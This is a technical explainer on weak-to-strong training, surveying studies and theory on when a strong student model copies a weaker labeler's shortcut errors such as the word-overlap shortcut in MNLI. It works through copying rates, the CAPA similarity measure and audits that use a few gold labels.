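$$\text{bad labels from the shortcut} \approx \text{pool size} \times \text{share of counterexamples} \times \text{error rate on them}$$

In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) counted the pairs with complete word overlap in MNLI and in a pool of similar pairs that a Llama-2 model generated. They found 241 counterexamples in MNLI, slightly fewer than the 261 that McCoy and colleagues counted when they built HANS. The last column applies the invented labeler's 80% error rate.

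| Pool | Pairs | Complete overlap | Counterexamples | Estimated bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI training set | 391,722 | 2,380 | 241 (0.06%) | 193 |
| Generated by Llama-2 | 1,819,813 | 26,554 | 2,194 (0.12%) | 1,755 |

Counterexamples are about twice as common in the generated pool, so the same labeler would produce about twice the share of bad labels there. The count for that pool is less certain because its labels are the ones the generator aimed for, and nobody checked them.

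In a real audit, most of the pool has no gold labels, so the auditor has to estimate the share of counterexamples from a sample. Say a program finds that the overlap rule covers 6,000 items in a pool of 100,000 (these numbers are invented too). People label a random 300 of the 6,000 and find 45 counterexamples, or 15%, with an interval of roughly 11% to 19%. That puts the total at about 900 counterexamples. With an error rate of 80%, about 720 of them have bad labels. Sampling uncertainty alone puts that number anywhere from about 530 to 910.

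The 80% error rate is the weakest part of this estimate if it comes from templates, because real counterexamples may be easier or harder than constructed ones. The 45 counterexamples from the sample can be used to check it. If the labeler got only 20 of them wrong, or 44%, the better estimate would be about 400 bad labels.

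## Experiments on which labeler errors a student copies

Labeling errors harm a student model only if it learns to repeat them. Most of the evidence on when this happens comes from Burns and colleagues, who measured how often students repeat their labelers' mistakes and varied the pattern of those mistakes. They didn't use counterexample sets like HANS, so their results are indirect evidence about shortcut errors.

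### How often students agree with their labelers

*Agreement* is the share of test items on which the student and the labeler give the same answer. In all three settings that Burns and colleagues studied (language tasks, chess puzzles and comparisons of chatbot replies), ordinary fine-tuning produced high agreement, often noticeably higher than the labeler's accuracy. A student whose agreement exceeds the labeler's accuracy must be repeating some of the labeler's errors. If the labeler is right on 70% of the items, the two can share correct answers on at most 70%, so any agreement above that comes from shared mistakes.

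In a task with two labels, the raw copying rate follows from three averages. If $w$ is the labeler's accuracy, $s$ the student's accuracy and $g$ their agreement, then

$$\text{copying rate} = \frac{g + (1 - w) - s}{2(1 - w)}.$$

Suppose the labeler scores 70%, the student scores 76%, and they agree on 84% of items. The copying rate, the share of the labeler's errors that the student repeats, is (0.84 + 0.30 − 0.76) / 0.60, or about 63%, even though the student scores higher than the labeler.

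Larger students repeated fewer of the labeler's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. But when there are only two possible labels, a student that is better at the task will also agree with fewer wrong labels, so greater accuracy alone may explain part of the trend.

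Copying also increases during training. When the student was much larger than the labeler, its accuracy on gold labels often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the median PGR by about 15 points over training to the end. Finding that moment requires gold labels, and stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels still fell 10 points short of the best result. An auditor with saved checkpoints could score each one on counterexamples to see when the student starts to make the labeler's mistakes.

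Burns and colleagues also tried a *confidence loss*, a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the weak labels. It reduced the student's agreement with the labeler mainly on items the labeler got wrong. For the smallest labeler and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

### Equal error rates, different patterns

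Burns and colleagues first studied which errors students copy in a case where the student could imitate its labeler perfectly. They ran the SciQ questions, a science dataset, through a mid-sized language model and recorded the model's internal features. Each labeler was a linear classifier that used only the first few of these features. The student was a linear classifier that used all of them, so it could match any labeler by ignoring the extra features. The researchers trained the labelers on 10,000 examples and had them label another 13,000 for the student.

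They compared three kinds of weak label:

| Source of the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A classifier that uses some of the student's features | Little or no improvement on the labeler |
| Gold labels with random flips, at the same error rate | Much more accurate than its labels |
| A classifier that uses 300 features, with random flips added | About as accurate as that classifier without the flips |

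The third result is the most informative because those labels contained both random errors and errors the student could predict, and the student removed the random ones but kept the rest. Li and Cai's theory roughly implies this for a student that can represent all of its labeler's error, although their theorems assume squared loss and this experiment used logistic regression.

The second experiment used ordinary fine-tuning on the language tasks. For each dataset, the team started from gold labels and flipped enough of them to match the weak model's error rate. Only the choice of items differed:

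| Items with wrong labels | What could help a student predict the errors |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model got wrong (the usual case) | Whatever pattern the weak model's errors have |
| Random items | Nothing |
| The longest inputs | Length |
| The shortest inputs | Length |
| Items on which the ceiling model was least confident | Difficulty for the student |
| Items on which the ceiling model was most confidently right | Ease for the student |

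PGR varied widely between these sets. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on the weak model's own errors often improved for a while and then began to fit the errors. Students began to fit the errors much sooner when the longest inputs had the wrong labels.

In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues made the weak model trivial to copy. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave its answer, such as "I think this is correct", and then asked for the student's own answer. The average PGR fell to 0.002 ± 0.003, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, it fell to 0.046 ± 0.108, from about 0.8. The loss still helped on several tasks, but it can't be relied on to protect a student when the labeler's errors are very easy to predict.

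### Why a shortcut is probably easy to copy

Errors from a shortcut resemble the length-based errors more than the random ones. Word overlap, a photograph's background and an answer's length are all visible in the input, and a strong pretrained model can almost certainly detect them. If a labeler relies on one of these features, the student can predict its errors and so fit the weak labels better by adopting the same rule. This is an inference from the experiments above, which varied length but did not test a labeler that had picked up a shortcut on its own.

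The pressure to copy a shortcut may be much weaker than in those experiments. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels on the longest inputs, all of the labeler's errors followed one simple rule. In the invented pool of 10,000 items from the first section, the shortcut accounts for 180 wrong labels. A student that follows the shortcut matches those labels but disagrees with the correct labels on the other 20 counterexamples. It agrees with only 160 more labels, or 1.6% of the pool, than a student that gets every counterexample right.

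However, the student can adopt the shortcut without unlearning much, because the shortcut gives the right answer on most of the items it covers. Flipping the labels of the longest inputs, by contrast, contradicts what the student has learned about every long input. Most of the counterexamples also have wrong labels, and the results of Min and colleagues suggest that a few hundred labels can be enough to change how a model treats word overlap.

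Some indirect evidence suggests that models favor conspicuous features. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting true-or-false judgments from a language model without labels for the task. One dataset contained political statements whose truth was unrelated to their political leaning. Most methods picked up the political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. The study had no weak labeler, so it shows what a model tends to find when labels give it little guidance. A student with thousands of mostly correct labels has much more guidance.

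### Measuring mistakes that two models share

A student may also resemble its labeler before it sees any weak labels. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this resemblance and tested whether it predicts how much the student gains from training.

Agreement is a poor measure of resemblance, because two accurate models agree on most items even if their errors are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of items and both wrong on 1%, for a total of 82%. An older measure, *error consistency*, corrects for this. It is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong, minus the share expected by chance, divided by the largest possible excess over chance. If these two models are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of items, their error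 consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues changed this measure in two ways. Theirs, called CAPA, counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses each model's probabilities instead of only its top answer:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities:

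$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\, p_2(o \mid x),$$

where $x$ runs over the $N$ questions and $o$ over the answer options. For questions with $m$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1 - \bar{p}_1)(1 - \bar{p}_2)}{m - 1},$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA is 0 for two models with unrelated errors, positive if they share more mistakes than chance would produce, and negative if they share fewer. With two options and no probabilities, it reduces to error consistency.

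For the training experiment, the team paired four labelers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. They trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used, with a version of the confidence loss. The average accuracies over the 180 runs were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak labeler | 79.2% |
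| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% |
| Labeler or ceiling model right | 89.2% |

From these averages, the PGR is 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46. Students gained more on tasks where they resembled their labelers less, with a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA and the gain. Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy. It fell to −0.35 after the team controlled for the accuracy gap between labeler and student, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes smaller gains, because they couldn't make two models less similar without changing their abilities.

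Their comparison with the ceiling model is more useful for an audit. On items that the labeler got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated about 28% of the errors that good labels would have prevented. Judging by the table, such items make up about 10% of the test data, so the repeated errors affect nearly 3% of all items. A few of these errors may be due to variation between training runs.

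The labeler and the ceiling model were both wrong on about 11% of the items. That is about half of the labeler's errors.

The student also learned some things from its labeler that the ceiling model had not learned. On items that the labeler got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time.

Like PGR, CAPA is an average over a whole test set, so a low value doesn't rule out a shared shortcut. Shared shortcuts may also become more likely as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 language models, the more accurate ones had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different developers. A student that already uses its labeler's shortcut can keep making the error because the weak labels don't correct it, whereas gold labels would.

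### Training data from a model with the same weakness

Zhang and Pavlick tested whether such a shared weakness gets worse when one model trains on another's data. They trained one copy of Llama-2-7B on MNLI to write new sentence pairs for a given label, and used another copy as an NLI classifier. They started with six versions of the classifier, trained on between 0 and 391,722 MNLI pairs, and trained each further on 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 generated pairs. For comparison, they also used equal numbers of original MNLI pairs.

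They expected accuracy to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS. This clearly happened for only one of the six starting points, the classifier trained on 20,000 pairs. The classifier trained on all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss didn't grow steadily with the amount of data. HANS accuracy was usually higher with original pairs than with generated ones.

As a check, Zhang and Pavlick selected generated pairs so that every entailed pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. After training on these, accuracy on the lexical-overlap counterexamples fell toward zero. The classifier could evidently learn the shortcut from training data, and the ordinary generated pairs just didn't push it that way very hard. The makeup of the overlapping pairs explains why:

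| Training data | Share of overlapping pairs labeled "entailment" |
|---|---|
| MNLI, gold labels | 89.9% |
| Pairs generated by Llama-2 | 91.7% |
| MNLI with weak labels (invented) | 98.0% |
| The deliberately biased set | 100% |

The third row assumes a labeler that gets all the entailed pairs right and 80% of the counterexamples wrong, like the invented one in the previous section. The shortcut fits that labeler's labels almost as well as it fits the biased set, so the mild result for generated data gives little reason to expect the same from weak labels. The biased set is still much more extreme in another way, because a third of its pairs have complete overlap, compared with 0.6% in MNLI. The labeler and the student were also the same size, and the generator wrote sentences to fit a label instead of labeling existing sentences.

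### Studies that come close to a direct test

Few researchers have trained a strong student on labels from a weaker labeler that uses a shortcut and then scored both on counterexamples. Liu and colleagues have studied weak-to-strong training with shortcuts in images, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent for HANS or for edited preference pairs. Several studies of other kinds of training partly answer the question of which labeler errors a student copies.

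Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, scored both the teacher and the student on counterexamples. They studied *distillation*, in which a student learns to match a teacher's scores for each answer, on MNLI, Waterbirds and two other datasets. Most of the students were smaller than their teachers, the reverse of the weak-to-strong case. The students usually relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, and the two models' answers often differed most on the counterexamples.

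Those extra errors may not have come from the teacher. On the text datasets, students trained without a teacher scored within about one point of the distilled ones on counterexamples. The students probably learned their shortcuts mostly from the training data, or were too small to learn anything better. Some students also got counterexamples right that their teachers got wrong.

Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, trained a student model, XLM-RoBERTa, on labels from much larger language models. The task was to find names in text and classify them, for example as people or organizations. When the student missed a name or marked its boundaries wrongly, the labelers had also made an error at the same place in about 80% of cases. The figure was 63% when the student marked text that was not a name,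 and 55% when it put a name in the wrong class.

The student seems to have copied some kinds of error much more than others. This may be because a labeler that regularly leaves out a certain kind of name, or always includes the title before it, gives the student a consistent rule to learn. However, these percentages are shares of the student's errors, not copying rates, and they include errors on difficult passages that a student trained on clean labels might also have made.

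These students hardly improved on their labelers. On the OntoNotes dataset, the labeler had an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed and invented names) of 66.2, the student 65.5, and a student trained on clean labels 82.0. On another dataset, the student recovered about 8% of the gap between its labeler and a student trained on clean labels. Strong students often recover about half, although the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

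Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found a similar ceiling for RoBERTa when Qwen models labeled its training data. When they read through the errors, labeler and student both did badly on rare classes. Adding more weak labels soon stopped helping. They explain this by splitting the student's expected error into two parts:

$$\text{error} \approx \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\right]$$

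Here KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, $P$ is the true distribution of labels for each text, $P_S$ is the labeler's, and $\hat{P}$ is the student's. More labels bring the student closer to its labeler, which shrinks the second part but leaves the first unchanged. Strong students can do better than this limit at first because they start with knowledge their labelers lack, but they should lose that advantage with unlimited weak labels.

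A student's confidence may not reveal which errors it has copied. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* that a strong model can become confidently wrong in its labeler's blind spots. If so, auditors who check only the student's least confident answers would miss these errors.

### Students that can predict human errors

Burns and colleagues caution that their results may be too optimistic about human labelers. Their students had not been trained to predict what a small language model would say, and the larger students seemed to be bad at it. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from so much human writing. A person's errors might then be as easy for a student to copy as a weak label written into the prompt.

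The caution applies especially to preference labels. Language models are trained on many examples of what people praise and complain about, so a student could learn "the answer this rater would like" more easily than "the better answer". Current models have probably also been trained on far more model-written text than the student models of 2023, which could make model labelers' errors easier to predict.

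The results also call for caution because the students had probably seen many of the tasks during pretraining, at least indirectly, and may have resisted wrong labels partly because they already knew the answers. The student in the AlexNet experiment had learned from unlabeled images, so it did not have this advantage, but it still recovered about 40% of the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments with people, such as third graders, as the weak labelers to find out whether human errors spread more easily.

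## Predicting inheritance before the student is trained

A pilot student requires gold labels and computing time, so an auditor would like to predict its errors from the labeler's test scores alone. Two lines of theory suggest that this is possible only in special cases. The first concerns how common counterexamples are in each model's training data, and the second concerns which errors the student can represent.

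### Three minority shares

Liu and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training on data in which a shortcut fails for a minority of examples. Their theory uses that minority's share of three datasets:

- $\eta_\ell$ is its share of the labeled data that trained the labeler.
- $\eta_u$ is its share of the unlabeled pool.
- $\eta_t$ is its share of the test set, so $\eta_t = 0.5$ for a balanced test and 1 for a test made only of counterexamples.

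In this model, each example has core features, which determine the label, and group features, which show whether the example is typical. For a photograph of a cow, the core features describe the animal, and the group features describe whether it stands in the usual pasture. Both the labeler and the student can use the core features alone or multiplied by group features. The correct rule gives these products no weight, but the labeler learns from a limited number of noisy labels, so it gives them some by accident. That weight does more harm when the test set has a different mix of groups from the training data.

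The two models may pick up different group features. A matrix $\Xi$ measures how much these features overlap. It is zero if the two sets are unrelated and the identity matrix if they are the same.

The first theorem gives the labeler's expected squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, when the datasets and the number of core features are all large:

$$\text{labeler} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}\left(p_W + \|(\eta_t - \eta_\ell)\,\mu_W\|^2\right)$$

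Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, $d$ is the number of core features, and $n$ is the number of labeled examples. The number $p_W$ is one more than the number of group features the labeler uses. The vector $\mu_W$ runs from the center of the majority group to the center of the minority group in the labeler's representation, measured in units of the spread within a group. One part of the labeler's error comes from noise alone. The other part, the shortcut term, grows with the squared difference between the minority group's share of the training data and its share of the test set.

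The second theorem gives the student's error:

$$\text{student} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}\left(p_{WS} + \|(\eta_u - \eta_\ell)\,\mu_W + (\eta_t - \eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\|^2\right)$$

The vector $\mu_S$ is the student's version of $\mu_W$, and $p_{WS} = 1 + \|\Xi\|_F^2$ is never larger than $p_W$. The full formula has another term, which is negligible when the pool is large. The student's shortcut term therefore depends on two gaps, one between the labeler's training data and the pool and one between the pool and the test set. The second gap matters only to the extent that the two models share group features.

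If the two models encode the group identically, then $\Xi$ is the identity and $\mu_S = \mu_W$. The pool's share cancels, since $(\eta_u - \eta_\ell) + (\eta_t - \eta_u) = \eta_t - \eta_\ell$, so the student's shortcut term equals the labeler's. This is expected, because a student with the same features and a large enough pool will reproduce its labeler.

If the encodings are unrelated, $\Xi = 0$ and only the first gap remains. If the pool also has the same minority share as the labeler's training data, that gap is zero and the shortcut term vanishes.

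These two cases show that the labeler's score alone cannot predict whether the student will inherit the shortcut. Let $R = \|\mu_W\|^2$, and suppose that counterexamples make up 10% of both the labeler's training data and the pool. On a test made only of counterexamples, the labeler's shortcut term is $(1 - 0.1)^2 R = 0.81R$. The labeler's test score is the same in both cases, but the student's shortcut term is $0.81R$ if the encodings are identical and zero if they are unrelated.

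### When the shares differ

The next table applies the formulas to a balanced test set and a student whose group features are unrelated to the labeler's.

| Minority share, labeler's data | Minority share, pool | Labeler's shortcut term | Student's shortcut term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.16$R$ | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.16$R$ | 0.16$R$ |
| 50% | 10% | 0 | 0.16$R$ |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.01$R$ | 0.09$R$ |

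In the third row, a labeler with no shortcut term produces a student that has one. With unrelated encodings, $\eta_t$ drops out of the student's formula, so the student's error is the same on counterexamples as on ordinary items. Comparing its accuracy on the two groups therefore wouldn't reveal the extra error. An auditor would have to compare it with another student, such as the ceiling model.

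The last row is Liu and colleagues' example of outright failure, in which the student ends up worse than its labeler. The labeler's error is proportional to $p_W + 0.01R$ and the student's to $1 + 0.09R$, so the student gains

$$p_W - 1 - 0.08R,$$

which is negative when $R > 12.5\,(p_W - 1)$. If the labeler uses a single group feature, $p_W = 2$ and the threshold is 12.5. The centers of the two groups would then be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. Beyond that point, no amount of weakly labeled data would make the student better than its labeler.

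The threshold itself is doubtful. When a fraction $\eta$ of the examples belongs to the minority, the difference between the groups adds $\eta\|\mu_W\|^2$ to the mean square of the group features, but the proof uses $\eta^2\|\mu_W\|^2$. Redoing the calculation for a student whose features carry no information about the group gives a gain proportional to

$$p_W - 1 - \frac{0.07R}{1 + 0.24R},$$

which stays positive however far apart the groups are. A mismatch between the shares still reduces the gain under the corrected formula. So the theory supports the claim that mismatched data make the student worse, but this example doesn't establish that the student can fall below its labeler.

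### Balancing the pool can backfire

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on Waterbirds, BFFHQ, ImageNet-9 and BG-COCO, a dataset they made by combining cats and dogs from COCO photographs with new backgrounds. In its imbalanced training set, 95% of the cats are in living rooms or dining rooms and 95% of the dogs are in parks.

The experiments used five pretrained vision models, which makes ten possible pairs, and the less accurate model in each pair was the labeler. Training changed only a final classification layer added to each model, leaving the pretrained features fixed. The test sets were balanced, with 451 images per group for Waterbirds, 198 for BFFHQ and 250 for BG-COCO. The ImageNet-9 test set had 810 images with random backgrounds. The *gain* is the student's accuracy minus the labeler's.

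| Labeler's training data | Change in the pool | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | More minority images | Rose in 36 of 40 cases | Rose in 29 of 30 |
| Imbalanced, as in the original dataset | From the original minority share to 50% | Fell in 32 of 40 cases | Fell in 22 of 30 |

Each case is one pair of models on one dataset. ImageNet-9 has no worst group. The second row is surprising because balancing the groups, a standard remedy for shortcuts when the labels are correct, usually made the student worse here. The labeler stayed the same while the pool changed, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student.

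Counting the wrong labels suggests one reason. Take an invented labeler that is right on 95% of ordinary images and 60% of counterexamples. If counterexamples make up 5% of the pool, 6.75% of the weak labels are wrong, and fewer than a third of those wrong labels are on counterexamples. In a balanced pool, 22.5% of the labels are wrong and nearly nine in ten of the errors are on counterexamples. The student then sees more errors, and they follow a much clearer pattern. (This differs from the mechanism in the theory, where the labeler's errors come from noise.)

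Developers usually can't change the labeler, but they often have some control over the pool. A developer who learns that a labeler relies on the background might collect more images of birds on unusual backgrounds. These results suggest that doing so helps only if someone other than the labeler labels the new images.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require group annotations for the pool. It starts from a student already trained on the weak labels:

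1. Keep the fraction of the pool on which the student is most confident.
2. Retrain the student on the weak labels of those items, with a loss that punishes disagreement less severely.

The loss is the *generalized cross-entropy*,

$$\frac{1 - p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to the weak label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes ordinary cross-entropy, $-\log p$. If the student gives a weak label a probability of only 1%, the ordinary loss is 4.6, while the generalized loss with $q = 0.7$ is 1.4. A label that the student confidently rejects therefore has less influence on it.

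The table gives the average relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training. A relative improvement of 32% would raise an accuracy of 50% to 66%.

| Dataset | Balanced labeler, imbalanced pool: average | Worst group | Biased labeler, balanced pool: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
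| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved a biased labeler, a balanced pool and the same vision model, MAE. On Waterbirds, the relative improvement exceeded that of the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues by 5 to 6 points in average accuracy and 3 to 4 points in worst-group accuracy.

With a biased labeler and a balanced pool, most of the benefit came from the first step. On Waterbirds, using the whole pool instead of the confident part lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 points, while switching back to the ordinary loss lowered it by 2.4. The images the student was most confident about came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. The remedy therefore works largely by throwing out the counterexamples, which brings the pool closer to the labeler's training data.

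The remedy therefore depends on the student having low confidence on counterexamples. A student that had learned the shortcut and applied it with high confidence would keep the bad labels. The method also needs some tuning. Liu and colleagues searched over several values of $q$ and of the fraction to keep, and they describe using a fifth of the balanced test set as validation data. A developer without balanced gold labels might choose worse values.

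### The same labeler error, two different students

The second obstacle to a forecast is the filtering that Li and Cai describe. In their example from the first section, the labeler's error has two components, with mean squares of 4 and 1, and the student can represent only one of them. A student trained on clean labels would have an error of 2.

| Error the student can represent | Error it can't represent | Labeler's total error | Student's error |
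|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Training a student reduces the error in the first case and increases it in the second. More generally, a labeler with an error of 5 can produce a student with an error anywhere from 2, if the student filters out everything, to 7, if it filters out nothing.

Choosing the most accurate labeler can therefore be a mistake. Suppose labeler A has an error of 10, of which the student can represent only 0.1, and labeler B has an error of 1.1, of which the student can represent 1. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of one of the proofs. B is far more accurate, but a student trained on B's labels inherits ten times as much error as one trained on A's.

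In a simulation, Li and Cai ranked labelers by accuracy and by their value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the labelers' errors were spread evenly in all directions, but 0.34 when the errors had structure. Li and Cai leave open whether real labelers behave this way. Shortcut errors are structured, but a strong student can probably represent most of them, so they are closer to the second row of the table.

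Other properties of the two models, such as their regularization, also matter, and a score on counterexamples does not measure them. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that a student can correct for a labeler with too little regularization. They also show that the student can outperform the labeler if the student's regularization suits the task better.

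### What unlabeled data can't settle

An auditor could train students on the weak labels without any gold labels, then compare the students' outputs with the labelers' on any number of items. Li and Cai prove that even this may not show whether training helped.

In their example, each item has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. One labeler outputs $2u + z + v$ and another outputs $-2u + z - v$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$ from the first labeler and $-2u + z$ from the second. The correct answer is either $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ or its negative.

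| Mean squared error | Correct answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | Correct answer is $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of labeler 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Labeler 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of labeler 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Everything the auditor can observe is the same in both cases, but the right decisions are opposite. If the first answer is correct, the auditor should use labeler 1, and training a student on its labels makes the result worse. If the second is correct, the auditor should use labeler 2. Any rule that uses only unlabeled data to decide whether a student improves on labeler 1 will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

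Test scores would distinguish the two cases in this example, because labeler 1 has a much larger error in one than in the other. Li and Cai therefore give a second example in which test scores don't help either. Labeler 1 outputs $u$ and labeler 2 outputs $v$, and each is the best possible model that uses only that feature. The correct answer is either $u + v + 2z$ or $u + v - 2z$. The student can output only a constant multiple of $u - v + 2z$.

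In both cases, each labeler now has an error of 5 and the ceiling model has an error of about 3.3. But the student trained on labeler 1's outputs has an error of 4.8 in the first case and 7.5 in the second. Knowing the exact overall error of both labelers and the ceiling model is therefore not enough to predict whether training a student on labeler 1 would help.

### What a few gold labels add

The missing information is small. If $g$ is the labeler's output on an item, $s$ the student's and $f$ the correct answer, the student's improvement in mean squared error is

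$$\text{gain} = \text{mean}(g^2) - \text{mean}(s^2) - 2\,\text{mean}\big(f\,(g - s)\big).$$

We can compute the first two terms from the models' outputs alone, but the third requires gold labels to estimate a single average. For labeler 1 in the three-feature example, the first two terms are 6 and 5, and $g - s$ is $v$. The mean of $f \times v$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which answer is correct, so the gain is $-1$ or $+3$. With noiseless labels, one gold item can distinguish the two cases, because $f \times v$ is positive on every item in the first case and negative on every item in the second.

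Real problems need more labels. The number grows with the inverse square of the gain to be detected, so detecting half the gain takes four times as many labels. Li and Cai simulated how many random gold labels are needed for a 90% chance of correctly answering every question in a set, where each question is about whether a gain is positive. When the questions all depended on the same missing average, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for either 2 or 256 questions. When the averages were independent, the number rose from 175 labels for 2 questions to 749 for 256.

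Only items on which the labeler and the student disagree contribute to the third term. An auditor who just wants to know which of the two is more accurate can therefore save money by labeling only those items. An auditor looking for copied errors needs to label the items on which the two agree, because with two possible labels all copied errors are among them.

Random gold labels miss rare errors, just as random test samples do. Li and Cai show that the loss from kinds of input missing from the gold items depends on $(1 - p)^n$, the chance that $n$ random items include none of a kind that makes up a share $p$ of the inputs. For example, 1,000 random MNLI pairs have about a 51% chance of containing no counterexample to the word-overlap shortcut. The theory doesn't cover counterexamples that an auditor collects on purpose.

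### Using a labeler's failure

Both theories assume linear models with squared loss, so neither describes full fine-tuning of a language model, which is the usual case. Even the experiments on real images used frozen features. Fine-tuning changes a model's features, so a student might learn to represent an error that it would at first have filtered out.

In Liu and colleagues' theory, the labeler's shortcut comes only from noise in a limited training set and disappears with enough labeled data. But BERT learned the word-overlap shortcut from nearly 400,000 sentence pairs. A shortcut that persists with that much data is probably more regular than the errors in the theory, and so easier for a student to copy.

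The negative results still matter, because if the labeler's scores can't determine the student's errors in these simple settings, there is little reason to expect them to in general. Special cases may be predictable, such as a student with nearly the same features as its labeler, but an auditor would need evidence that such a case applies. The similarity measure from Goel and colleagues helps somewhat, but it adds little to what the accuracy gap between the two models predicts.

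If the labeler fails on a set of counterexamples, that is a reason to test the student for the same shortcut. An auditor who can't test for every shortcut should start with those that the labeler follows most consistently and that affect the most items in the pool. Finding out whether the student inherits the error requires the pilot, with gold labels for the test items and a ceiling model for comparison.

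The pilot pool should contain the same share of counterexamples as the full pool. Adding more to get a clearer result could change the student's accuracy, as changing the share did in the image experiments even with the same labeler. If known, the share of counterexamples in the labeler's training data is also worth recording. A large difference from the pool is a reason to run the pilot even when the labeler has passed its tests.

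## Looking for shortcuts that no test set covers

Tests of single shortcuts miss the ones that nobody has thought of. They can also miss a serious failure that involves only known shortcuts, because two shortcuts can compensate for each other. Researchers have written programs that search for shortcuts, usually with help from a language model, but so far these have mostly found shortcuts that people already knew. No such program can determine from the data alone which of two features will keep predicting the label when conditions change.

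### How two shortcuts can hide each other

*Peel, Don't Whack* gives a rule for how a linear classifier behaves when it uses several shortcuts. In effect, each feature casts a vote. The core, which is the feature that should determine the label, votes for the correct answer, and so does every shortcut that agrees with it. Misleading shortcuts vote against it. The classifier is right when

$$s_c + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j > 0,$$

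where $s_c$ is the strength of the core and $s_j$ is the strength of shortcut $j$. For logistic regression with unlimited data, a feature's strength is the logarithm of its odds of agreeing with the label in training. A feature that agrees 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and so a strength of about 1.4.

Suppose the core has a strength of 1 and two shortcuts, A and B, have strengths of 1.5 and 1.2. The table gives the total vote in each case. A negative total means a wrong answer.

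| Misleading shortcuts | Classifier uses A and B | After removing reliance on B | After removing reliance on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| A only | 0.7 | −0.5 | 2.2 |
| B only | 1.3 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| A and B | −1.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The original classifier passes a test for A and a test for B, because the core and the other shortcut together outweigh the misleading one. It fails when both shortcuts are misleading. If a developer then removes its reliance on B, for example by training it on copies of the data in which B varies at random, it starts to fail whenever A is misleading, because B no longer helps to outweigh A. The worst case improves from −1.7 to −0.5, but the answer is still wrong.

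The core only has to be stronger than all the remaining shortcuts combined, so it isn't always necessary to remove every shortcut. For example, if B had a strength of 0.8, removing A would be enough.

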